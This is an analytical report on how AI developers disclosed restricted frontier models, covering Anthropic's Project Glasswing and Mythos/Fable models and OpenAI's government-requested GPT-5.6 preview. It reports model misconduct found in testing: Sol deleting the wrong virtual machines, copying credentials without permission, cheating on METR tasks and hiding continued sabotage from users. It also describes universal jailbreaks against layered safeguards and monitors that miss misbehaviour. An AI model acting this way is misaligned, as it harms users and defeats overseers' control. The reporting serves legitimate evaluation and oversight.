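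The launch page did not mention that partners had to keep their findings confidential. It said only that partners would share information with each other "to the extent they're able". The restriction became public through press reports, and Anthropic relaxed it within the programme's first two months. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* quotes a spokesperson saying that the partners had asked for confidentiality. Tech Brew, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives the same explanation. Under the new terms, partners could share findings with other companies, governments, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public if they followed responsible disclosure practices.

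Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had pressed for the change, writing to Anthropic's chief executive that no organisation "should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, financial regulators had been making a similar point in private because the programme excluded most bank supervisors. OpenAI had handled this better in 2019, when it published the terms of its GPT-2 partnerships.

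Anthropic roughly quadrupled the programme on 2 June. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It again did not name the organisations. A plausible reason is that a list of organisations busy fixing serious flaws would interest attackers, but Anthropic did not give this reason in the announcement, and it had named 11 partners in April.

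In October, Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move to one tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which also covers newer models.

### What is in the system card

Of the eight items on the disclosure checklist, the card is strongest on test results and incidents. Anthropic describes its own failures in far more detail than Google, OpenAI or xAI did in the late documents of 2025. It also corrected the card openly, disclosing in a note dated 8 April that, among other things, it had removed a quotation that came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

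The card gives less detail about snapshots. Unless Anthropic notes otherwise, the card's results come from the final snapshot with safeguards in place. But specialists who studied whether the model could help someone make biological weapons used an earlier snapshot without safeguards against harmful requests. Anthropic's automated tests suggested that the two snapshots were about equally capable in this area. Some outside testers also had early snapshots. Readers can usually tell that a result came from an earlier snapshot, but not how much earlier or how different it was.

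The section on safeguards is clear about the main point, which is that partners had fewer of them than ordinary customers would. Anthropic used automated classifiers to watch for three kinds of activity:

- prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms
- high-risk work that has some legitimate uses
- common security work that someone could misuse

Anthropic monitored all three kinds but blocked none of them, so that defenders could work without interruption. In generally available models with strong cyber abilities, it planned to block the first kind and, in most cases, the second. It kept its filters for chemical and biological weapons on this model, with controlled exemptions. It also urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse harm.

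Anthropic names several of its outside testers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, both tested the model before release. Andon Labs examined its behaviour, and Eleos AI Research assessed its welfare. But Anthropic does not name the testers who mattered most to the release decision. The card refers to "government organizations" and "external partners", and summarises cybersecurity tests without saying who ran them. In those tests, the model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a company network, which the testers estimated would take an expert more than 10 hours. The network had no active defences. The model failed in a second simulation, of an industrial system.

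Naming a tester also doesn't give readers the tester's own opinion. Anthropic says it took METR's findings into account in its risk assessment. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines Anthropic's February risk report. It covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR says in it that the review does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic writes in a footnote that its decision to restrict the model's release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, which is its safety framework, Anthropic assesses chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research in the card, and concludes that catastrophic risks remain low. It does not assess cyberattacks, the reason for the restriction, under the policy. Anthropic therefore made the decision outside its published rules and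 was more cautious than they required. But outsiders had no stated threshold for checking the decision, and nothing in the framework would have stopped Anthropic from reversing it.

Some of the gaps in the card are not really secrets, because Anthropic or others filled them elsewhere.

| Left out of the card | Published elsewhere | Still undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Partners' names | Eleven on the launch page, and a few more later, such as the internet company Cloudflare | Most of the first group and the 150 added in June |
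| Start of partner access | "Several weeks" before launch; early customers confirmed on 26 March | Exact dates, and which partner had which snapshot |
| Confidentiality terms | Press reports of the original rule and its relaxation | The contracts |
| Cybersecurity testers | The UK AI Security Institute's own evaluation | Who else tested the model |
| Number of vulnerabilities found | A technical post on launch day, then a public dashboard | Most partners' individual results |
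| Conditions for wider release | Later statements that Anthropic first needed much stronger safeguards | How strong the safeguards would have to be |

### Hashes as proof of undisclosed flaws

The argument for withholding the vulnerabilities is that a full description of an unpatched flaw helps attackers immediately, while users stay exposed until somebody writes a fix and they install it. When *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described the model's findings on launch day, more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. By software industry convention, the finder tells the developer privately and usually waits 90 days before going public, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

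While details of a flaw are withheld, outsiders have to trust the finder's claims about it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that their secrecy made some claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes of 15 documents about unpatched flaws.

A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone with the file can calculate the same string, but nobody can practically work backwards from the string to the file, or make a different file that produces the same string. Anthropic could therefore publish a document's hash in April and keep the document secret until a fix was out. If the released document's hash matched the one from April, Anthropic must have had that exact document in April. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

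Publishing a hash prevents a company from claiming a discovery and filling in the details afterwards. It proves little else until the document comes out. As Carlini and colleagues note, the files "could be empty". A hash does not show that a flaw is real or serious, or that the model found it without help. The 15 documents are also a tiny sample of the thousands of flaws that Anthropic said it had found.

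Anthropic later extended the method to a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers a standard set of details, including the severity ratings that Claude and any outside reviewer had given by then. This is an improvement because the company cannot quietly lower an exaggerated rating later. The dates are less reliable, because the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared in public. Outsiders can verify only the date of public appearance, and for that somebody has to keep copies of the ledger as it changes.

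### What happened to the 90-day report?

On day 45, Anthropic published an interim update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reporting that partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. It gave partners' results mostly as totals, with a few examples. It was more specific about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, in which the model had flagged 6,202 vulnerabilities as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that about 91% were real and 62% were of high or critical severity. Anthropic had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

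Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. The 90 days had just begun, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and volunteers were overloaded. Some volunteers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic promised "much more detail" once patches were widely in place. The full report was due by 6 July, but Anthropic does not seem to have published it. The company could argue that its May update met the promise, since it came within 90 days and covered both lessons and fixes. But Anthropic called it "an initial update", so readers could reasonably have expected another.

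Anthropic neglected its public dashboard over the summer. In June, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software vulnerabilities, found 10 flaws that had passed the 90-day mark without Anthropic revealing them. These were not necessarily late, because Anthropic's launch-day promise allowed up to 45 more days. In a later VulnCheck review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Anthropic had not updated the dashboard from 22 May until about the end of August. The detailed public record was therefore more than six weeks old on 6 July.

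Garrity also found that the dashboard's summary counted 421 patched flaws, while the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Garrity doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were real because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This inference is weaker, since Anthropic also counts an entry as withdrawn when someone edits its details and it gets a new hash.

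By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. The totals include flaws that other Claude models found, so they don't measure what Mythos Preview achieved alone. Anthropic had also reduced three of its running totals since October, mainly after finding duplicates, and explained the reductions on the site. Ten days later, DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) described new research questioning whether the project was delivering on its promises.

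### Was the restriction justified?

Several security specialists thought the warnings were mostly marketing. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he said it was "just not true" that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models did, and he objected to a company that "just says 'trust us'". An expert interviewed in the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) went further and called the warnings hype that would help Anthropic corner the market.

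Davi Ottenheimer, another security writer, points out in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* that the system card's cybersecurity section gives no count of newly discovered flaws, no list of them and no rate of false alarms. Someone who read only the card therefore could not evaluate the claim that made headlines. But Anthropic published the count the same day in a technical post, along with outside contractors' check of 198 reports, so the complaint is partly about where Anthropic put the evidence. In June, flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) advised organisations to put off any decision that relied on the model's claimed abilities until the report due on 6 July.

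The best independent evidence supports Anthropic's claims about the model's abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no stake in Anthropic's sales, ran its own tests and called the model "a step up over previous frontier models", in a text that OODA Loop reproduced. When directed to do so and given network access, the model carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks that would take professionals days.

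Schneier's objection may still be partly right, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. Carlini and colleagues described Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, as "extremely competent" at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into working attacks. In one test on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, and nearly all the successes depended on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already patched. Computing reported that Cloudflare saw the same difference in its own tests, where other models found some of the same bugs but could not turn them into working attacks. The big advance was probably in exploitation, the ability that makes wide access dangerous, and the headlines about thousands of discovered flaws gave little indication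 of it.

Those discoveries were also less impressive than they first looked. At launch, Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity ratings in 89% of the 198 reports they checked. Garrity later found that, among flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received five reports, of which one was a real vulnerability. Anthropic cited Cloudflare's view that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers, but left out Cloudflare's warning, reported by Computing, of many false alarms, especially in C and C++ code. Both assessments could be true of different code.

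None of this makes the restriction look unreasonable. A model can be dangerous without being right every time, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works. The low patch rate supports keeping the details secret, since most of the flaws are still unpatched, but it also suggests that the defenders' head start was achieving less than Anthropic had hoped, at least in open-source software. Large companies fix their own code faster, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing the model.

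The complaint about unequal access is harder to answer. The first named partners were mostly among the richest technology companies, and a confidentiality rule initially prevented them from warning anyone else about what they found. Anthropic responded by adding partners, relaxing the rule and giving $4 million to open-source security groups. In June, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It had admitted about 200 organisations by then, and it expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

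## What did OpenAI disclose when the US government asked it to limit GPT-5.6?

OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 models at the US government's request, less than three months after Anthropic made its own decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. From 26 June to 9 July 2026, only a small group of partners could use the GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI announced the request on the first day and published a long system card with the preview, whereas the first users of GPT-4 and Grok 4 had to wait for documentation. But OpenAI did not name the partners, explain how they were chosen, or say what had to happen before everyone else got access.

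### The executive order of 2 June

The preview began 24 days after President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The order, which the Federal Register published on 5 June, sets up a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to models with strong cyber abilities. It also prohibits any mandatory licensing or advance clearance of AI models, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*.

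Officials first have to decide which models the order covers. According to another law firm's summary, Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and CISA, which protects civilian networks, 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cybersecurity capabilities. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials.

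The government can then have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A May draft of the order had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed version also added the Secretary of Commerce to the consultations.

The 60 days ran out on 1 August, three weeks after GPT-5.6 became generally available, so the official test for a covered model may not have existed at any point during the preview. OpenAI said at the time that it was still working with the administration to develop the framework. The order probably explains why the two sides were talking, but it doesn't supply a published rule that the government applied in making its request. Park's description of the restriction in *The Federal Gate* as a "direct result"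 of the order therefore seems too strong.

"Voluntary" was also a doubtful description by late June. Anthropic had withdrawn access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after a directive from the Commerce Department. MacRumors (2026) reported that the administration forced the withdrawal even though Anthropic had gone through a voluntary government review and added safeguards in response to the government's comments. OpenAI described what it received as a request, and perhaps it was free to refuse, but it had just seen a competitor withdraw two models despite cooperating with the government.

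### What OpenAI announced, and what others reported

On 26 June, OpenAI explained the restriction in almost the same words in a blog post, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), and in the system card. It said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch and, at the government's request, was starting with "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". The blog post added that partners would use the models through OpenAI's API and Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI planned to make all three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, generally available "in the coming weeks". Sol was the most capable, followed by Terra and then Luna, which was the fastest and cheapest.

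Park quotes a memo to staff in which Sam Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". OpenAI's public wording could mean that the company simply told the government who its partners were, whereas Altman's description means that the government could turn a customer down. That power is central to who controlled the preview, but OpenAI did not mention it in either of the documents it published that day.

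The number of partners came from the press. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites Bloomberg for the figure of 20. It adds that these partners had access through Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, which OpenAI's post did not mention. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes "around 20 government-approved organizations".

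A few possible names emerged later. A personal blog, ndurner's *GPT 5.6 release*, lists three people as having had preview access, including Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. When the models became generally available, OpenAI published praise from early customers such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Lovable, which makes an app-building tool. It did not say when these customers had received the models or whether they were among the 20. If they were, the preview had a broader purpose than giving defenders of critical infrastructure a head start.

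OpenAI also left it unclear whether it would have held a preview without the government's request, and how long that preview would have lasted. In the same blog post, it gave a second reason for a "phased release", saying that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. That would be a sensible reason for a preview even if no government had asked for one.

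The preview restricted Luna along with the other two models, even though Luna scored below GPT-5.5, which was already public, on three of the four cybersecurity tests in OpenAI's later launch post. On a set of hacking challenges, for example, Luna solved 85.2% and GPT-5.5 solved 88.1%. Cyber ability alone does not explain the restriction well, and OpenAI did not offer another explanation. It also did not say whether the government's request covered all three models or only Sol.

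The end of the preview was even less well documented than its beginning. DataNorth's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna* reports that the Commerce Department approved a broader launch, but it is a thin source for a significant government decision. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-5.6* (2026), says that general availability followed a limited preview, but mentions neither the government's request nor any approval.

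### Two system cards, 13 days apart

OpenAI promised in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) to publish an updated version when the models became generally available. It published the update, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), on the day of general availability, 13 days after the preview card. Readers can compare the two cards to see what a developer adds when a model moves from one stage to the next.

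The first card already contained plenty that did not flatter OpenAI. Four named external evaluators had tested Sol:

- SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found record scores on several expert-level biology tests. It concluded that the model could give substantial help to some actors.
- Irregular, a security company, found Sol's ability to carry out cyberattacks equal to GPT-5.5's or slightly greater.
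- METR found that Sol cheated on its software tasks so often that it did not trust its own measurement of the model's abilities.
- Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in earlier models.

OpenAI also disclosed failures that occurred while its own staff were using Sol. In one case, the model could not find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it ran destructive clean-up on three others. In another, it copied stored login credentials to a different machine without permission. Simulations of internal coding work suggested that Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

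The second card repeats all of this. The ratings under OpenAI's safety framework are also unchanged. All three models are rated "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, one level below "Critical". The main differences are these.

| Subject | Preview card, 26 June | General-release card, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Describes the request and the sharing of partners' participation | Removed |
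| Main points in the introduction | Five | Six; the new one is that Sol's cyber safeguards block "roughly ten times" more potentially harmful activity than previous models' did |
| OpenAI's decision on safeguards | Sufficient "for the preview period" | Sufficient for general availability |
| Share of high-risk cyber examples that monitoring caught | 81.6% overall; 71.6% of prompts; 81.0% of outputs | 80.6% overall; 74.9% of prompts; 79.8% of outputs |
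| Same measure for biology | 94.8% overall | Unchanged |
| Cyber ability, in the safety-training section | Better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks | Better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets |
| External tests of abilities and behaviour | SecureBio, Irregular, METR, Apollo Research | The same four, plus the UK AI Security Institute |
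| External tests of safeguards | A general mention of outside testers | Four unnamed private organisations, with access from 3 June, and the UK AI Security Institute |
| Access to fewer cyber restrictions | Describes the programme for verified users | Adds an account-security requirement and limits on high-risk organisations and places |

Someone who read only the second card, from July, would not know that the government had influenced the release. One sentence about the request would have been enough to tell them, and it was worth including because people will go on using that card as the record of GPT-5.6. There is an argument for leaving the request out, since it was over by then and a system card is mainly about the model.

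OpenAI did not list the changes either, so a reader has to compare the two cards to find them. It could easily have listed them, since both cards carry a dated note about a correction to some charts on 27 June.

### The British results

The most important additions came from the UK AI Security Institute, which OpenAI had given early access to Sol. Unlike the June card, the July card summarises the institute's work on cyberattacks, sabotage, monitoring and safeguards.

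In the cyber tests, the institute found a clearer improvement over GPT-5.5 than Irregular had. Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, but it failed to finish a second simulation with stronger defences. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks if directed to and already given access. Ten attempts is a small sample, and the institute noted that real networks are larger and more complex. The result may still explain why OpenAI changed its wording about what Sol could not do. Sol's success in the first simulation is hard to reconcile with the older claim that it is bad at exploiting flaws, but fits the narrower claim that it can't reliably beat hardened targets on its own. OpenAI left the older claim in the July card's introduction, so the card now contains both.

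The institute also tested whether Sol would sabotage research on AI safety, and found no confirmed case on ordinary research tasks. When it placed Sol partway through a task where sabotage had already begun, the model actively continued it about 1% of the time, roughly the same rate as GPT-5.5. In 76% of those cases, Sol reasoned about the sabotage privately and did not mention it to the user. The institute separately found that Sol's reasoning was a good guide to its behaviour, but that monitors given only its actions were much less reliable.

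Its findings on safeguards were the most worrying. GPT-5.6's safeguards work in layers:

1. OpenAI trains the models to refuse dangerous requests.
2. While Sol or Terra writes an answer, classifiers read patterns in the model's internal activity. If the patterns look dangerous, the system pauses the answer.
3. A separate reasoning model reviews the conversation and either blocks the answer or lets it continue.
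4. Other software looks for suspicious behaviour across many conversations from the same account.

A "universal jailbreak" is a technique that gets past such defences on many forbidden requests. In both cards, OpenAI reports that it used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. A reader in June could reasonably have found this result reassuring.

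The July card adds that the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing so far. The institute often developed them within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI had worked to fix the specific jailbreaks that the institute reported, but the institute expected to find more like them. Its testers had advantages that a criminal would not have, since they could see the exact policy wording, the reasoning of the model that reviews conversations, and live feedback from the classifiers. Even so, the July card's account is much more worrying than the June card's, and evidence like this would justify starting with a small group.

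OpenAI gives no dates for these rounds. The institute may have finished its first tests before 26 June, in which case OpenAI left out a serious finding, or it may have done most of the work during the preview. A date beside each external evaluation would show which. OpenAI does say that the four private organisations got access on 3 June, over three weeks before the preview card came out, and kept testing for more than a month, including after the preview began. It says that before general availability it fixed everything they found, but it does not describe any of their findings.

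Neither card reports a test by the US government, although the authorities that asked for the restriction had seen the models' capabilities in some form. The July card includes a good deal about what British officials thought of Sol but doesn't give American officials' views.

### Did the preview teach OpenAI anything?

In its June post, OpenAI warned users that the safeguards might sometimes block or delay legitimate work, and called this "part of what the preview is designed to test". It said feedback would help it reduce unnecessary blocks before the wider release.

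OpenAI did not report the results of the preview. The July card attributes no finding, incident or change to the preview partners. In the launch post, OpenAI says only that it worked with expert organisations and trusted partners during the preview "to pressure-test defenses and strengthen safeguards". That is probably true, but OpenAI does not say how many attacks the partners tried, which succeeded, how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work, or what it changed as a result. Lovable's testimonial in the same post is far more specific. Its co-founder says that GPT-5.6 took about 25% fewer steps than the previous model and reduced stuck runs by 15%.

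OpenAI's new claim of blocking "roughly ten times" more potentially harmful activity is a comparison with previous models, so it doesn't show whether the preview led to stricter safeguards between 26 June and 9 July. OpenAI gives no starting figure or method. "Potentially harmful" is a loose category, and a system can block more of it by blocking more of everything. OpenAI concedes that the measures "can create friction for benign users", and offers users of ChatGPT and Codex an easy way to retry a blocked request on a less capable model. It does not say how often the cyber safeguards block legitimate requests, which is needed to judge whether the tenfold increase was worthwhile.

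The monitoring scores don't settle the question. Overall, the system caught slightly fewer high-risk cyber examples in July than in June, and it missed nearly one in five both times. OpenAI chose difficult cases for that test, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be much lower. Between the two dates, some scores rose and others fell, all by small amounts, and OpenAI does not explain the changes.

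OpenAI probably expected to loosen the safeguards after the preview but decided to be more cautious instead. It describes its July position as "a more conservative approach" while it strengthens the system against attackers who adapt. The British jailbreaks are an obvious reason for this caution, but OpenAI does not make that connection, and it presents the approach as its normal practice of starting strictly and adjusting later.

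### Should a government choose the first users?

The case for government involvement starts with the order's stated purpose. Early access for trusted partners is meant to "strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", according to the order as quoted by BGR. Project Glasswing followed the same reasoning, but the government now takes on part of the role that Anthropic had played alone. Officials may know about threats and weak points that a company does not. They also have no product to sell, and they can examine several developers at once.

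The evidence on Sol gives this argument some support. According to OpenAI, Sol scored 73.5% on a benchmark that measures progress towards working attacks on a browser's JavaScript engine, against 74.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The government therefore had good reason to take an interest in a model that nearly matched it on this benchmark and that OpenAI planned to sell to anyone.

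OpenAI agreed to the preview because it thought this was the best route to broader availability within weeks. But it wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it withholds the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks. OpenAI had a commercial interest in saying so, but the point about defenders is a good one. Twenty organisations are a tiny share of those that need to fix their software. The others gain nothing from a preview unless the twenty share what they find, and OpenAI did not say whether they had to.

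OpenAI also argued that the model helps defenders more than attackers, but that argument is weaker now than it was in June. It depends on Sol's inability to complete attacks on hardened targets, and many real targets aren't hardened. If the British institute could get past the safeguards within hours, a short delay to strengthen them was worth some inconvenience.

Outside critics objected mostly to how closed the process was. Park complained that the most capable model OpenAI had built was a "ghost" to most developers, and that the partners' names were not public. The Stack called the partners "a special club". The harm in this case was probably small, since others were shut out for less than two weeks. A longer preview would do more harm, because early access to a leading model is worth money. A company that the government had left out could not find out whether it had failed a security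 check, applied too late, or been overlooked.

There are good reasons to keep some of this private. As with Glasswing, the partners' names could interest attackers, and parts of the government's assessment would be useful to them. But those reasons don't apply to the criteria for choosing partners, the agency that made the decisions, the number of applicants it refused, or the conditions for ending the preview. Government approval could serve the same purpose as the neutral board that *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommended, but only if outsiders can see the rules the government follows. The classified threshold in the June order makes that harder, because even after August a developer could say its model was below the threshold and outsiders couldn't check.

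## How are customised versions for particular users described?

Developers often give particular users a customised version of a model, and usually point readers to the original model's system card. Whether that card is enough depends on what the developers changed.

### Three ways to customise a model

Further training changes a model's weights, so the result is strictly a new model. Tests of the original are only a guide to the new version, and sometimes a poor one, as Owain Evans found with GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code. After further training, a developer should repeat its tests, including tests of things it did not mean to change.

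A developer can also change a model's safeguards without changing its weights. Removing a classifier that blocks hacking requests doesn't make the model better at hacking, so tests of its abilities without safeguards remain valid. Conclusions about risk are less likely to remain valid, because they often assume that the safeguards will work. Outsiders need to know which safeguards apply to which users, and how often those safeguards fail.

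The lightest way to customise a model is to change its instructions, tools or computing effort (roughly, how long it works on an answer). Even these changes can matter a good deal. In June 2026, Anthropic found that a new model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely fixed the problem on its own website by changing the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation. A company that builds its own product on the model writes its own instructions, so it doesn't automatically get that fix. Test results like these should be reported with the settings used, and even the default settings can vary. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 works at high effort by default in the company's coding tool and at medium effort on its website.

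Many products combine these methods. Microsoft described GPT-4 in Bing as "customized for search", which could have meant any of them. The table lists the main cases since 2025.

| Version | Base model | What the developer changed | Eligible users | Separate evaluation published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Same weights as the matching Mythos model | Extra safeguards; a weaker model handles some requests | Any customer | Partly: tests of the safeguards, in a shared system card |
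| Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Same weights as the matching Fable model | Fewer safeguards for cybersecurity or biology | Vetted organisations and individuals | Partly: most tests of dangerous abilities, in the shared card |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | GPT-5.4 | Further training to refuse less security work | Vetted defenders | No separate system card known |
| Claude Gov | Claude models that Anthropic did not name | Fewer refusals with classified material, among other changes | US national security agencies | None known |
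| Deep Think, olympiad version | Gemini | Further training, extra instructions and hours of computing | A small group of mathematicians and academics | A competition score only |
| Deep Think, subscriber version | Gemini 2.5 | A faster variant of the olympiad version | Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan | Yes, a model card |

### One model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a single system card, where it describes them as two configurations of a model with the same weights. Fable 5 is for general use. Its classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead, and the user sees a notice. Developers who use the API get a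 refusal unless they opt in to this fallback.

Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards lifted. It went first to the partners in Project Glasswing, as an upgrade to Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the recipients as a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. *Behold Mythos!* lists the shared model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

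Anthropic notes for each test which configuration it used. The results divide roughly like this:

- For the ability to carry out cyberattacks, it tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and reported no results for Fable 5.
- For alignment, it mainly tested the bare Mythos 5 model and ran a smaller check on Fable 5.
- For biological and chemical weapons, experts mostly worked with an earlier snapshot that Anthropic had trained without the usual refusals. Some automated tests used the final Mythos 5.
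- For resistance to jailbreaks, testers attacked Fable 5 or a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

Testing the bare model is the right choice for dangerous abilities because it gives something close to the worst case and shows what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards. The biology tests are a slight exception, because the experts used weights that neither group of customers received. Anthropic expected the two snapshots to have broadly similar abilities but did not compare them directly. In September, Anthropic wrote in the card for the next pair that all the evaluations in the section on catastrophic risks used the final snapshot, but explained a few pages later that several of the biology scores came from an earlier one.

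### Can Fable borrow another model's results?

Anthropic left out Fable 5's cybersecurity scores because the classifiers fired consistently in its tests. Opus 4.8 would then take over, so Fable 5 would perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8, which already had its own card. On one test of attacks on browser software, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

This argument depends almost entirely on the classifiers. On a test that required working attacks on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. A Fable user has roughly Opus 4.8's abilities if the classifiers work, but anyone who gets past them has Mythos 5's. In the launch post, Anthropic showed that Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber tests when the safeguards simply blocked answers, but nobody in those tests tried to evade the safeguards.

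Other tests did involve evasion. An automated attacker completed 5% of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 under its normal safeguards. A public contest drew about 100,000 attempts and produced no universal jailbreak, but its participants attacked the modified Opus 4.8. The private contest on Fable 5 itself drew about 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions within hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable 5 through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a whole one. It was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

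Fable 5's safeguards needed strengthening within weeks. When the model returned on 1 July after its withdrawal, it had a new classifier that, in more than 99% of cases, blocked the jailbreak that had prompted the government's action, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The claim that Fable 5 was no more dangerous than Opus 4.8 therefore depended on the classifiers in place at the time, whereas the Mythos 5 scores still applied to the weights.

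Anthropic made a similar inference about alignment, writing in the launch post that Fable 5's would be similar to Mythos 5's because the underlying model was the same. But some requests to Fable 5 are passed to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic acknowledges in the card's section on risk that Fable 5's behaviour will generally be a mixture of the two models'. It ran about 440 simulated investigations of Fable 5 with safeguards on, against about 2,900 of the model without them. The Fable 5 tests covered only attempts at misuse, and requests fell back to Opus 4.8 in more than half of the conversations. Fable 5 proved harder to misuse than Opus 4.8. The inference is probably sound for ordinary use too, since Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 had similar alignment scores and early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable sessions.

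Anthropic's reasoning about cybersecurity became weaker in September, with Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic now allowed Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code, though not to write attacks that use them. It again concluded that Fable "does not provide an uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8", because the classifiers had fired in all its tests of cyber ability. That is plausible for writing attacks, which Fable 5.1 still passes to Opus, but much less convincing for finding vulnerabilities. On an internal test with widely used open-source programs, the weights behind Fable 5.1 produced at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, while Opus 4.8 had managed 61.5% in June. The card includes separate tests of vulnerability finding in its section on safeguards, but Anthropic should have limited its general conclusion to exploitation.

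Safeguards can also reduce a model's useful ability. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reported 55.8% for Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. Publishing both scores was helpful because most customers can buy only the lower-scoring version.

### What exactly is Mythos?

Anthropic uses the name "Mythos" for more than one configuration. In June, it planned to give some biology researchers the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and its cyber safeguards still in place. The Glasswing partners' version had its cyber safeguards lifted instead. Anthropic called the biology researchers' version Fable 5 in one paragraph of the launch post and Mythos 5 in another.

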